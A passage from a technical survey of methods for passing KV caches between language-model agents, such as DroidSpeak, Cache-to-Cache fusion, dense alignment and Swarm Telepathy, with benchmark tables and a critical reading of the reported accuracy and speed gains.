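HyLaMAS writes 53% to 80% fewer tokens than the text chain and runs 1.16 to 2.78 times as fast. Its accuracy is sometimes higher and sometimes lower, and with 100 questions most of the differences could be due to chance. At 9B, it beats the single model on only two of the six benchmarks.

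An ablation on MedQA with the 9B model suggests that the transfer adds little to accuracy. Accuracy was 88% with both kinds of state, 87% with only the KV cache, 84% with only the recurrent state, and 90% with neither. None of the last three results differs significantly from the first. The last agent also reads the question and can answer it alone. The transfer may still shorten the answer, from 979 tokens to 825.

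The same paper's SelectKV method trims the cache of an ordinary transformer. It ranks each agent's new entries by how similar their keys are to the agent's final hidden state and how much they differ from neighboring keys, then keeps the top 90%. It never trims entries inherited from earlier agents. On Qwen3-4B, trimming lowered accuracy by at most one point on five benchmarks, but by six points on HumanEval+.

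The choice of which entries to keep can greatly affect accuracy. On MedQA, SelectKV scored 62%, keeping a random 90% of entries scored 56%, and keeping the most recent 90% scored 11%. Keeping only recent entries probably did so badly because it drops the start of the text, and language models tend to direct a lot of attention to the first few tokens regardless of their content.

### Reusing a cache to avoid reading twice

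Much of the work on sharing caches aims only to save time, because the receiver could read the text itself. *DroidSpeak* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) transfers caches between models that share an architecture but have different fine-tuning, such as a coding agent and a testing agent with the same conversation history. For Llama-3.1-8B on one A100 processor, reusing the cache of a 40,000-token input takes 0.08 seconds, compared with four seconds to read the input.

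Such a system succeeds if the receiver performs as well as one that reads the text itself. When the whole cache was reused, most of the eight model pairs lost more than half of their accuracy on HotpotQA. Liu and colleagues then reused one layer's cache at a time and recomputed the rest. Only about 11% of layers were sensitive, meaning that reuse lowered the score by more than 10%. The sensitive layers differ between model pairs but vary little with the input.

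DroidSpeak finds the sensitive layers in advance and has the receiver recompute them while the rest of the cache loads. This makes prefill about 3.1 times as fast and raises throughput up to fourfold, with negligible loss of quality. In practice it recomputes more than the 11% of layers that are sensitive. *LRAgent* (2026) describes the recommended setting as recomputing a third of the layers, and uses 11 of 32 for Llama-3.1-8B.

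Recomputation that starts partway through the network requires hidden states as input. The *LRAgent* version of DroidSpeak can take these from the previous model, but this increases the amount of data transferred, since one layer's hidden states can take up about twice as much memory as its keys and values.

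## Fusing the caches of two different models that read the same input

Khare's averaging works only for caches of the same shape. Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, removed this restriction by training a network, the fuser, that takes both models' caches and computes changes to the receiver's. The two models can then differ in width, depth, attention heads and tokenizer. Both still have to read the same input, so the sender can't supply new text, only information from its own weights, such as facts the receiver didn't learn in training.

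### Two preliminary experiments

Fu and colleagues first tested whether a cache can become more useful without becoming longer. Putting a few solved examples before a question often raises accuracy. This may be because the model attends to the examples while it writes its answer, or because the examples improve the keys and values of the question's tokens during prefill. To separate the two effects, they ran prefill over the examples and the question together, then deleted the examples' cache entries before decoding.

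On MMLU-Redux, a corrected subset of MMLU, accuracy was 58.42% with the question alone, 63.39% with the examples included, and 62.34% after the examples' cache entries were deleted. The question's own entries therefore retained about four fifths of the gain. The experiment used only one model, so it does not show whether another model could supply a similar improvement.

Using the improved entries in a single layer raised accuracy only for layers 4 and 16, by 0.10 and 0.03 points, and lowered it for the other 26. Using them in the five best layers together worked slightly better than using them in all 28, but Fu and colleagues had picked those five layers on the same questions they used for the test. These results led them to give the fuser a gate for each layer.

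It is unclear which model this was. The appendix names Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. Only Qwen3-0.6B has 28 layers, but it scores 35.5% on MMLU-Redux in the main results. Qwen3-1.7B also has 28 layers, and Khare measured its score at 57.4%.

In the other experiment, a three-layer network learned to convert the last-layer cache of Qwen3-4B into that of Qwen3-0.6B by minimizing the squared difference from the receiver's own cache for the same text. In a two-dimensional plot of 300 samples, the original caches of the two models lay far apart, while the converted ones fell inside the receiver's region. Because the network was trained to produce this match, the plot doesn't show that the receiver can use the converted cache. Zhang and Xin's translated hidden states also resembled the receiver's own but still ruined its accuracy.

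The converted caches covered only part of the region that the receiver's own caches occupy. Fu and colleagues attribute this to differences in how the two models encode text. Squared-error training would shrink the covered region somewhat anyway, because a network that can't predict a value precisely minimizes its error by predicting an average.

### Matching tokens and layers

The fuser combines the caches position by position, so every receiver token needs a partner in the sender's sequence. To find it, the software converts each receiver token back into text and runs the sender's tokenizer on that text. The partner is the resulting token, or the longest one if there are several.

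Suppose the receiver has one token for "unhappy" and the sender splits the word into "un" and "happy". The software would pick "happy", the longer piece. Since the two sequences must have the same length, the sender apparently reads "happy" where the receiver reads "unhappy". Such losses should be uncommon for English text. In over 80% of sequences, picking the longest piece or the first one made no difference. Formatting tokens, such as those that mark the start of a user's turn, have no direct counterparts in the other model, so the software pads the shorter stretch.

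The software pairs layers from the top down. If the sender has $L_S$ layers and the receiver has $L_R$, receiver layer *n* gets the sender's layer

$$G(n)=n+L_S-L_R$$

Qwen3-4B has 36 layers and Qwen3-0.6B has 28. If the larger model is the sender, pairing layers from the top matches the receiver's layer 28 with the sender's layer 36 and layer 1 with layer 9, so the sender's first eight layers go unused. Matching by relative depth would pair the receiver's layer 14 with the sender's layer 18 instead of layer 22. Fu and colleagues tried both and found that pairing from the top worked slightly better.

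### Inside the fuser

Each receiver layer has its own fuser, with one network for keys and another for values. For the key of token *i* at layer *n*, the calculation runs as follows:

1. The software joins the receiver's key and the sender's key into one long vector.
2. A linear layer and a small feed-forward network turn this vector into a set of features, *z*.
3. From *z*, the fuser computes an update $\Delta_h$ for each of the receiver's attention heads and a weight $\alpha_h$ that scales it.
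4. A gate $g_n$, which is either 0 or 1 after training, switches the updates for the whole layer off or on.
5. The software adds the result to the receiver's key.

In symbols,

$$z=\mathrm{MLP}\!\left(W\,[\,k^{R}_{n,i}\,;\,k^{S}_{G(n),i}\,]\right),\qquad k'_{n,i,h}=k^{R}_{n,i,h}+g_n\,\alpha_h(z)\,\Delta_h(z)$$

Suppose one head of the receiver has the key (1, 2), the update is (0.4, −0.2) and the weight is 0.5. The key becomes (1.2, 1.9) if the gate is open and stays (1, 2) if it is closed. The weight depends on *z*, so it can differ from token to token, while the gate is the same for every input.

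A gate that jumps between 0 and 1 gives training no gradient to follow. During training, the fuser therefore uses a smooth version:

$$g_n=\sigma\!\left(\frac{a_n+\varepsilon}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $a_n$ is a learned number, ε is random noise and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The temperature τ falls from 1 to 0.001 during training. Without noise, $a_n=0.5$ gives a gate value of 0.62 at the start and practically 1 at the end. After training, the gate is open if $a_n$ is positive.

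The fused cache has as many entries as the original. The receiver decodes from the fused cache alone, and each token it generates gets an ordinary cache entry.

The fuser is large. *Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026) reports 478 million parameters, or 956 megabytes, for the pair Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen3-0.6B, which is 80% of the receiver's 596 million. It also gives the combined width of the two models' keys and values as 2,304 numbers per token and layer. Of these, 2,048 belong to the receiver, so only about a ninth of the fuser's input comes from the sender.

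### Training on general conversations

Training updates only the fuser, using the first 500,000 examples of OpenHermes 2.5, a general collection of instructions and replies. Both language models read the prompt, the fuser combines their caches, and the receiver predicts the reply from the fused cache. The loss is the usual next-token prediction loss.

One pass over the data takes 1,929 steps and between 45 and 54 GPU-hours, depending on the sender, but most of that training may be unnecessary. With Qwen2.5-0.5B as sender, accuracy on MMLU-Redux rose from 35.5% to 40.4% in the first 50 steps and to 44.3% by step 300, then fell to 42.9% by the end. Rossi and colleagues also found that accuracy peaked by step 300 when they repeated the training.

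### Results with a small receiver

In the main experiment, the receiver is always Qwen3-0.6B and the benchmarks are multiple-choice exams. OpenBookQA and ARC-Challenge cover science, and C-Eval is in Chinese. In the text baseline, the sender writes a short message that the receiver reads along with the question. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| System | MMLU-Redux | OpenBookQA | ARC-Challenge | C-Eval | Average |
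|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver alone | 35.5 | 39.2 | 41.0 | 32.0 | 37.0 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B alone | 38.4 | 45.6 | 42.1 | 40.2 | 41.6 |
| – as sender, text | 41.0 | 44.0 | 49.5 | 35.9 | 42.6 |
| – as sender, fused | 42.9 | 52.6 | 54.5 | 41.8 | 48.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B alone | 32.3 | 32.6 | 33.6 | 31.3 | 32.4 |
| – as sender, text | 43.3 | 41.2 | 50.0 | 35.3 | 42.4 |
| – as sender, fused | 44.4 | 47.8 | 53.4 | 40.8 | 46.6 |
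| Qwen3-4B-Base alone | 1.0 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 5.7 | 2.6 |
| – as sender, text | 43.9 | 46.4 | 53.9 | 38.9 | 45.8 |
| – as sender, fused | 44.0 | 53.2 | 55.4 | 42.8 | 48.8 |

On average, fusion scores 9.6 to 11.9 points higher than the receiver alone and 3.1 to 5.4 points higher than communication through text. The abstract of Fu and colleagues' ICLR 2026 version gives a gain of 6.4–14.2% over individual models. Those two figures match fusion's lead over Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, the two senders that can take the test properly on their own.

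Part of fusion's lead over the text baseline may come from the baseline's tighter limits on what the sender can pass on. The baseline's prompt instructs the sender to describe the essential background knowledge in one sentence and not to answer the question. For fusion, both models read a prompt that ends with "The correct answer is", so the sender's cache can contain its choice of answer.

The saving in time is easier to explain. These are average times in milliseconds for one MMLU-Redux question with Qwen2.5-0.5B as sender, on one A100 processor:

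| Step | Receiver alone | Text | Fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender reads its prompt | – | 21 | 20 |
| Sender writes 80 tokens | – | 1,312 | – |
| Fuser combines the caches | – | – | 90 |
| Receiver reads its prompt | 27 | 32 | 27 |
| Receiver writes its answer | 281 | 231 | 308 |
| **Total** | **308** | **1,596** | **445** |

Writing the message takes 82% of the time in the text system, and fusion skips this step. Fusion takes 44% longer than the receiver alone. Over the four benchmarks, fusion is 3.5 times as fast as text with Qwen2.5-0.5B as sender and 1.5 times as fast with Llama. The 2.5-fold speed-up in the abstract is the average of these two. That average excludes a 14-fold speed-up with Qwen3-4B-Base, which is so high because that model tends to ignore the instructions and write very long messages.

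Combining fusion with text can also work better than either alone. On GSM8K, Qwen3-0.6B scored 41.2% by itself, 61.2% with another agent's written interpretation of the problem, and 62.6% with a fused cache instead. It reached 78.0% when given both the written interpretation and a cache fused over the problem and that interpretation.

### Long inputs and other pairs

For long inputs, Fu and colleagues trained new fusers on three quarters of LongBench-E, a set of 13 long-text tasks, and tested them on the rest. With Qwen2.5-0.5B as sender, fusion scored 37.3 on inputs of up to 4,000 tokens, compared with 33.5 for text and 30.5 for the receiver alone. Beyond 8,000 tokens, fusion scored 30.7, text 25.6 and the receiver alone 26.0. Fusion had an advantage in this comparison too, because the fusers were trained on these same tasks and the text system got no training.

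With the much stronger Qwen3-4B as sender, text nearly matched fusion on inputs beyond 8,000 tokens. The text score rose from 25.6 to 33.8, while the fused score rose only from 30.7 to 34.2. Averaged across all lengths, fusion scored 38.0, text scored 36.2, and Qwen3-4B alone scored 47.9.

For a further set of pairs, training used 15,000 exam questions from MMLU's training data, and the test was MMLU-Redux.

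| Sender → receiver | Sender alone | Receiver alone | Text | Fused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B → Qwen3-0.6B | 31.8 | 35.5 | 41.4 | 45.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B → Qwen3-0.6B | 39.9 | 35.5 | 43.7 | 46.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B → Qwen3-0.6B | 25.1 | 35.5 | 39.7 | 46.9 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B → Qwen3-0.6B | 38.4 | 35.5 | 41.0 | 46.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B → Qwen2.5-0.5B | 35.5 | 38.4 | 32.1 | 43.5 |

The last two rows swap the roles of the same two models. Fusion helps in both directions, whereas text lowers the accuracy of Qwen2.5-0.5B by 6.3 points. Fusion's average lead over text across the five pairs is 6.2 points by these scores, although the paper reports 8.59%.

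The four fused systems with Qwen3-0.6B as receiver score between 45.9% and 46.9%, whether the sender alone gets 40% or, like the coding model, scores at chance level. The coding model produces the highest fused score. This suggests that the gain does not come mainly from the sender's knowledge, because better senders should then produce better results.

### Where the gain comes from

Removing parts of the fuser shows that it depends heavily on the receiver's own cache. Replacing that cache with a projection of the sender's gave an average accuracy of 20.7% over the four benchmarks, below the 25% expected from guessing. Adding the fuser's output to the receiver's cache instead raised the average to 44.9%, and adding the gates raised it to 47.95%.

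The contribution of the gates is puzzling because more than 98% of them ended up open in the fusers trained on general conversations, so they selected almost nothing. The random noise in the gates may have made training more robust, or the three-point difference may be variation between runs. Gates matter more in fusers trained on exam questions, where only 53% stay open.

Another experiment kept Qwen3-0.6B as receiver and changed the sender. The averages cover the same four benchmarks.

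| System | Average accuracy | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver alone | 36.95 | |
| Receiver fine-tuned on the same data, no sender | 41.52 | 4.57 |
| Receiver fused with a copy of itself | 46.41 | 4.89 |
| Receiver fused with Qwen2.5-0.5B | 47.95 | 1.54 |

A copy of the receiver that reads the same prompt computes the same cache, so its cache gives the receiver no new information. The 9.5-point gain in the third row must therefore come from the training data and the fuser's extra computation. That is 86% of the total 11-point gain, which leaves about 1.5 points for the second model.

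Fu and colleagues point out that fusion with a different model gives the best result even though its fuser has the fewest trainable parameters. They conclude that added capacity can't explain the whole gain, and that the sender contributes a complementary understanding of the text. They compare the benefit of fusing a model with its own copy to that of the extra processing in latent reasoning.

Both conclusions are plausible, but the evidence for the 1.5 points is weak. All the training runs used the same random seed, and the MMLU-Redux score alone shifted by 1.4 points between step 300 and the end of training. The average was 46.6% with Llama-3.2-1B as sender, almost the same as with a copy of the receiver, and 48.8% with Qwen3-4B-Base, 2.4 points higher than with the copy. In an audit in *Draft-KV*, Wu, Meng and colleagues (2026) found that sending the released fuser the cache of a different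 question hardly changed its accuracy, which is consistent with these results.

Fu and colleagues also cite the cache's effective rank, a measure of how many directions it uses substantially. With Qwen3-4B as sender, fusion raised it from 388 to 395 for keys and from 532 to 560 for values, which they interpret as a sign of richer meaning. But random noise can also raise the effective rank, so the increase is weak evidence that the additions are useful.

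### Prompts and answer formats

Part of the gain may come from the receiver handling the prompt better. The evaluation prompt contains several lines of instructions and requires an answer in a fixed form. Khare instead gave the same receiver only the question, the options and the word "Answer:", then took the most probable option letter as its answer.

| Qwen3-0.6B | MMLU-Redux | ARC-Challenge | OpenBookQA |
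|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed prompt, alone | 35.5 | 41.0 | 39.2 |
| Detailed prompt, fused with Qwen2.5-0.5B | 42.9 | 54.5 | 52.6 |
| Plain prompt, alone | 43.3 | 52.7 | 53.6 |

Changing the prompt helps about as much as adding a second model and a 478-million-parameter fuser. The scoring method probably doesn't explain the fuser's gain. Rossi and colleagues also compared the probabilities of the option letters, and their receiver scored 34.9%, 39.9% and 39.2% on these benchmarks, nearly the same as in the original paper. With the released fuser, it scored 42.5%, 54.0% and 50.8%. This result confirms the gain and rules out unreadable answers as its main cause. Running the fuser with a plain prompt would show how much of the gain remains when the receiver starts from a higher score.

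Answer format certainly explains the scores of Qwen3-4B-Base. The model has had no instruction training and scores 1.0% on MMLU-Redux, far below chance, but it knows much more than this score reflects. Fusion uses some of that knowledge without making the model write anything, which Fu and colleagues see as a promising role for base models. But communicating through text also works, and the two methods differ by only 0.1 points on MMLU-Redux.

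### Stronger and misleading senders

A much stronger sender clearly does pass knowledge to the receiver. A fuser trained on exam questions, with Qwen3-4B-Base as the sender, raised Qwen3-0.6B's score on MMLU-Redux to 60.7%, compared with 46–47% with the small senders.

Fu and colleagues also built a more complex fuser, which first converts the sender's cache to the receiver's dimensions with a three-layer network. The sender in their test was Qwen3-4B, which does follow instructions. The receiver averaged 44.6% over the four benchmarks with text from the sender, 51.4% with the standard fuser and 68.7% with the complex one.

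These results leave it unclear why the smaller model should answer. Qwen3-4B alone averaged 76.6% and took 0.24 seconds per question, compared with 0.21 seconds for the system with the complex fuser. Like averaging, fusion would make more sense when the small model has to write a long answer and needs much less compute than the large one.

A weak sender can also mislead the receiver. In one example, a company has credit sales of $5,600, has collected $1,900 of that amount and owes $1,200 in salaries. The task is to calculate how much its income will rise if it switches from cash to accrual accounting. The correct answer is $5,600 − $1,900 − $1,200 = $2,500. The receiver, Qwen3-0.6B, chose this answer when working alone. The sender, Qwen2.5-0.5B, chose $3,700, and the receiver switched to that answer whether the models communicated through text or cache fusion.

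The receiver's original answer was correct partly by luck, because it miscalculated the result as $2,400 and then picked the nearest option. With fusion, it subtracted the collections from the sales but left out the salaries. Fu and colleagues expect such failures mostly when a very weak sender is paired with a strong receiver, and they say communication through text has the same limitation.

### Larger receivers

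A receiver with 0.6 billion parameters leaves plenty of room for improvement. In *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the released fusers for three pairs of models, whose receivers have 0.6, 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues followed the published recipe to train their own fuser for a 4-billion-parameter receiver. Each cell gives the receiver's accuracy in percent alone, with text and with fusion.

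| Sender → receiver | Tested by | OpenBookQA | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B → Qwen3-0.6B | Li and colleagues | 38.4 / 46.6 / 49.3 | 36.8 / 42.1 / 51.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B → Qwen3-1.7B | Li and colleagues | 66.0 / 70.5 / 65.5 | 72.6 / 73.9 / 67.6 |
| Qwen3-8B → Qwen3-4B | Wu and colleagues | 78.8 / 88.4 / 78.6 | 87.3 / 91.3 / 86.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B → Qwen3-8B | Li and colleagues | 83.2 / 86.9 / 80.6 | 89.6 / 91.6 / 89.0 |

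The smallest pair reproduces the original result. In the other three, fusion scores slightly below the receiver alone on both benchmarks, and text scores above it. On the harder MMLU-Pro, the 8B receiver answered 1,282 of 2,641 questions correctly by itself, 1,319 with text and 1,233 with fusion. Some of the losses are only a few questions, and Li and colleagues note that the losses depend on how the scoring program extracts answers, but all three pairs show a loss on both benchmarks.

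The original paper reports smaller gains for larger receivers and attributes this to their higher starting scores and to knowledge that both models share. Another likely reason is that a larger model already handles the detailed prompt well, so the fuser has less to fix. Neither reason explains why text still helps. In Li and colleagues' test, the sender's text contained only background knowledge, as in the original baseline, whereas Wu and colleagues passed the sender's draft answer, which is more informative.

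Wu and colleagues trained fusers for six pairs in all and tested each on five benchmarks. In 29 of the 30 cases, the fused system did worse than the receiver alone. Most of these receivers were small, so receiver size can't be the only problem. With Qwen2.5-0.5B as receiver, an 8B sender on its own scored 29.9 points higher on MMLU-Redux than a 0.6B sender, but switching to it raised the fused system's accuracy by only 3.5 points.

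One of those pairs, Qwen3-0.6B sending to Qwen2.5-0.5B, also appears in the original paper, where fusion raised accuracy on MMLU-Redux by 5.1 points. In Wu and colleagues' version, it lowered accuracy by 4.0 points. The original fuser for this direction was trained on MMLU exam questions and the later one on general conversations, which probably accounts for much of the difference. Wu and colleagues were also comparing fusion with their own method, and their fusers may have been less well tuned. This concern doesn't apply to the tests by Li and colleagues, who used the original fusers and reproduced their official outputs.

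Training a fuser may even hurt performance when the two models are closely related. Khare's averaging raised Qwen3-4B's score on ARC-Challenge to match Qwen3-8B's, while the trained fuser for the same pair left Qwen3-4B slightly below the score it gets alone. The prompts differed, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the larger model's cache contains useful information that the fuser failed to extract.

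### Both models must read the input

Fusion matches tokens by position, so it can't combine a coding agent's files with a planning agent's notes. Rossi and colleagues consider this a serious restriction, because developers often use several models so that each can work with different material. Both models also have to process the whole input for every question, which limits the time saved.

*CacheGraft* (Lakshman, Gu and colleagues, 2026) applies cache fusion to answering questions from a collection of documents, where the double reading matters less because it happens in advance. The system fuses the caches of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-0.6B for each passage and stores the result, which works because a passage's entries don't depend on the question that follows. When a question arrives, the small model loads the fused cache of the most relevant passage, reads the question and answers without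 the larger model.

Across five datasets, with and without perfect retrieval, the system beat the small model reading plain text in 29 of 30 comparisons, 17 of them statistically significant. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, one of the two judge models rated 79.4% of the system's answers correct when it had the right passage, compared with 73.0% for the small model alone and 86.5% for the 4B model. The released fuser had not been trained on such tasks, so this is the best independent evidence that its benefit extends beyond multiple-choice exams. But Lakshman and colleagues did not test a fuser that pairs the small model with a copy of itself, so the larger model's share of the gain is unknown.

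The fused system also writes longer answers, averaging 14.3 tokens compared with 8.2, which makes the correct phrase more likely to appear somewhere. The extra length cancels most of the time saved. An answer takes 574 milliseconds, compared with 334 for the small model reading text and 652 for the 4B model. The memory advantage is clearer, since the fused system needs 1.27 gigabytes on the processor and the 4B model needs 7.62. However, the stored caches for 100,000 documents take up about a terabyte.

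## Translating a cache for a receiver that has not read the text

Agents in a team usually hold different material. One may have read a contract while another has to answer a question about it. If they are different models, the latent message must carry the contract's content and also fit a network with different layers, attention heads and learned coordinates.

Cache-to-Cache can't translate a cache for a receiver that hasn't read the text, because it only updates entries that the receiver already has. If the sender has read a 2,000-token contract and the receiver has read only a 12-token question, none of the receiver's 12 entries corresponds to a token in the contract. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *See What I See, Know What I Think*, tested such a fuser with receivers that couldn't see the question, and the receivers solved at most 3% of the problems in MATH-500.

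Several methods published in 2026 write new entries into the receiver's cache, one for each token of the document. Others compress the document into a small summary and use it to adjust the receiver's own entries.

### Dense alignment: rebuilding the receiver's cache

Chen and colleagues first measured how much of a cache a receiver needs. Both agents were copies of Qwen3-4B, whose cache has 288 groups of keys and values (36 layers with eight heads each), and they set some of the groups to zero before the transfer. When the receiver could also read the question, ten groups gave 88.3% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 91.7% for all 288, and ten random groups did equally well. Without the question, accuracy stayed low with up to 150 groups, then reached 83.4% with 250 and 88.0% with all 288. The zeros themselves may cause some of the loss of accuracy, because a key of zeros gets a score of 0,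 which softmax turns into a positive weight that draws attention away from other tokens.

This result led them to translate the whole cache, in five steps:

1. The software undoes the rotary rotation of the sender's keys.
2. It pairs layers by relative depth. With $L_S$ sender layers and $L_R$ receiver layers, counted from 0, receiver layer *l* reads sender layer $\min(\mathrm{round}(l\,L_S/L_R),\,L_S-1)$. If the sender has 40 layers and the receiver has 36, layer 18 reads layer 20.
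3. For each group in the receiver, one small network converts the keys of a sender group and another converts the values. Each has a hidden layer 16 times as wide as the sender's vectors.
4. A learned gate between 0 and 1 scales the result for the whole group.
5. The software rotates the new keys to their positions in the receiver's sequence.

For a receiver with 288 groups and vectors of 128 numbers, these networks have about 300 million parameters in total. Wu and colleagues' figure implies about 38 million, which would be consistent with one pair of networks per layer instead of one pair per group.

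Training has two phases, and both language models stay frozen. In the first, both models read the same text and the adapter learns to reproduce the receiver's own cache:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{rec}}=\sum_{l,g}\left(\lVert \tilde K^{(l,g)}-K^{(l,g)}\rVert^2+\lVert \tilde V^{(l,g)}-V^{(l,g)}\rVert^2\right)$$

Here $\tilde K$ and $\tilde V$ are the translated keys and values for layer *l* and group *g*. This phase takes 30,000 steps on OpenHermes conversations. The second phase takes 2,000 steps on the training questions of GSM8K, MATH-algebra and ARC-Challenge, and uses the next-token loss on worked solutions that the receiver wrote after being given the correct answer. The receiver gets the question along with the cache in half of the examples, and only the cache in the other half.

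The table shows accuracy in percent for Qwen3-4B sending to Qwen3-8B. In the text baseline, the sender could write up to 2,048 tokens.

| What the receiver gets | GSM8K | MATH-500 | ARC-Challenge | MMLU-Redux | MedQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 81.1 | 49.2 | 91.0 | 72.1 | 53.0 | 91.2 |
| Question and text message | 88.1 | 76.0 | 91.7 | 80.8 | 67.4 | 90.4 |
| Question and aligned cache | 93.0 | 82.0 | 93.7 | 78.5 | 67.2 | 91.2 |
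| Text message only | 51.6 | 74.4 | 19.5 | 21.0 | 18.9 | 24.0 |
| Fuser's output only | 1.9 | 3.0 | 22.5 | 21.9 | 9.0 | 27.0 |
| Aligned cache only | 91.4 | 78.8 | 91.4 | 74.6 | 61.8 | 88.8 |

The last row is clear evidence that the cache conveys content, because the receiver answers well without seeing the question. Across six pairs of Qwen3 models, the aligned cache beat both text and fusion in 33 of 36 such comparisons.

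The lead over text means much less, because the text system scores below chance on the four multiple-choice tests. Qwen3-4B alone answers 89.2% of the ARC-Challenge questions correctly, and the text system would have scored about the same there if each message had contained only the letter of Qwen3-4B's answer. Either the messages left out what the receiver needed, or the receiver replied in a form that the scoring program couldn't read.

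When both models see the question, the aligned cache beats text on the three benchmarks closest to its training data for all six model pairs, but text wins on MMLU-Redux for all six and on MedQA for five. Part of the cache's advantage therefore probably comes from training on similar tasks. The results for Mistral-7B sending to Qwen3-4B without the question also support this, since the cache beats text on the three tasks close to its training data and loses on the other three.

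In a test with three agents, two senders each read one supporting document from HotpotQA and some irrelevant ones before any question was asked. The receiver later got the question and the remaining documents. The software translated the two caches separately, joined them and numbered their positions consecutively. With Qwen3-8B sending to Qwen3-4B, the receiver's answers exactly matched the reference in 56.0% of 7,241 cases. The rate was 23.8% when the senders' complete documents arrived as text, and 35.9% when a single model got the question and all the documents.

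The text here contains everything the senders read, so the cache can't add evidence. Chen and colleagues suggest that how evidence is represented matters, as well as whether it is available. A likelier reason for the gap is that the adapter trained for 5,000 steps on about 20,000 HotpotQA examples, while the text system got no training. Exact matching rewards short answers in the expected form, which is easy to learn from such examples. Training the receiver on the same examples with the documents as text would show how much of the lead remains.

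### Swarm Telepathy: a translator that also reads the words

Alabdulkareem, Tenison and colleagues (2026), in *Swarm Telepathy*, tested transfers among 12 models from six families, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Their translator is a small transformer with about 300 million parameters. It takes as input the sender's cache and the document's tokens, embedded using the receiver's embedding table.

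The translator has seven to nine blocks. In each block, the vectors for the document's tokens first attend to one another, then to keys and values from a group of neighboring sender layers, and finally pass through a feed-forward network. A linear layer turns the result into keys and values for a group of receiver layers. With 36 sender layers, 32 receiver layers and eight blocks, each block reads from four or five sender layers and writes to four receiver layers. The software then rescales the keys and values to their usual sizes in the receiver and rotates the keys.

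Different tokenizers cause no loss of tokens here, because the software places the sender's tokens by their characters. If a sender token has its midpoint at character *m*, inside receiver token *j*, which runs from character *a* to character *b*, its position is

$$p=j+\frac{m-a}{b-a}-\frac12$$

Suppose the receiver's token 10 is "unhappy" and the sender splits it into "un" and "happy". The midpoints of the two sender tokens are 1 and 4.5 characters into the seven-character word, so they get positions 9.64 and 10.14. Cache-to-Cache would have kept only "happy". A receiver token can attend to a sender token only if the sender token ends no later than the receiver token does.

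Training again begins with reconstruction and continues with prediction:

$$\mathcal L_{KV}=\mathrm{MSE}\!\left(\frac{\hat C}{\sigma},\frac{C}{\sigma}\right),\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{NLL}}=-\frac1{|y|}\sum_t\log p_R(y_t\mid \hat C,q,y_{<t})$$

Here $\hat C$ is the translated cache, *C* the receiver's own cache for the same document, σ the typical size of its entries, *q* the question and *y* the answer. Training uses the first loss for 5,000 steps and the second for 24,000. The data are 44 million tokens from English books, Wikipedia articles and the training sets of nine benchmarks. Training takes less than one GPU-day.

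The translator needs the document's text, so the receiver could read that text instead. The method saves computation, however. Llama-3-8B takes 53 milliseconds to read 1,000 tokens, while translating Qwen3-4B's cache takes 6 milliseconds. For 64,000 tokens, the times are 8.0 and 1.3 seconds.

To compare the method with text, Alabdulkareem and colleagues gave the sender a document and the receiver a question about it. In the text baseline, the sender summarized the document without seeing the question. Five prompts produced summaries with average lengths of about 115 to 780 tokens. For the cache message, the software translated the whole cache, then compacted it, also without using the question, to about as many entries as the summary had tokens.

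The table shows average scores over seven datasets. The first two columns are also averages over the five lengths. The last two are averages of separately reported scores for a receiver that gets the complete document, as text or as a translated cache.

| Sender → receiver | Summary | Compacted cache | Complete text | Complete cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B → Llama-3-8B | 42.9 | 57.8 | 63.6 | 63.8 |
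| Llama-3-8B → Qwen3-14B | 42.9 | 61.9 | 68.2 | 72.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B → Qwen3-4B | 38.0 | 56.2 | 61.4 | 65.7 |

The "40% higher accuracy" in the abstract is the relative difference between the first two columns. The absolute difference is 15 to 19 percentage points. For the first pair, it shrinks from 18.9 points with the shortest summaries to 10.7 with the longest. The fourfold speed-up applies separately to the sender's computing time and to the receiver's wait before its first token.

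The compacted cache is a better summary than a written one of equal length when both are made without knowing the question. Forwarding the complete text still scores about five to six points higher than the compacted cache. The complete cache matches or beats the text, but the translator had trained on four of the seven datasets. On LongHealth, a held-out test about long patient records, translated caches scored lower than text for nine of the ten sender-receiver pairs. For example, with Qwen3-4B as sender, Llama-3-8B scored 57.0% with the translated cache and 66.8% with the text.

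For the same reason, the paper's "retention" figures need careful interpretation. Each figure is the average, over 17 benchmarks, of the receiver's score with the translated cache divided by its score with the text. They range from 92% to 143%. SmolLM3-3B has the highest, partly because its score on MuSiQue rose from 11.5 with the text to 43.3 with the translated cache, a ratio of 378%. MuSiQue is one of the training datasets, and the low score with the text suggests that the model had trouble with the answer format.

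Other results show that the sender's cache gives the receiver more than the text alone does. On a Chinese exam covering 67 subjects, Llama-3-8B scored 51.2% and Qwen3-4B scored 69.7%. With Qwen's cache, Llama scored 65.1%, although the translator had been trained only on English. In another test, Gemma-3-4B wrote short captions for images. The text-only model Granite-3.3-8B correctly answered 21.1% of questions about the images from the captions, and 41.6% from Gemma's cache entries for the same captions. Those entries can contain visual details that the captions leave out, since Gemma computed them after processing the images. But part of the gain could come from what the translator learned in training about how to answer. Computing the entries for the same captions without the images would separate these two effects.

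Alabdulkareem and colleagues also trained dense alignment, adding a step to match tokenizers. It averaged 73.5 over the 17 benchmarks from Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-8B, slightly above their own method's 72.3, but only 43.5 from Qwen3-4B to Llama-3-8B, where their method averaged 63.5. Converting each group separately seems to work within a model family, but a translator that mixes layers and has access to the receiver's tokens seems to work better across families.

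### Latent Cache Flow and XKV: a summary of fixed size

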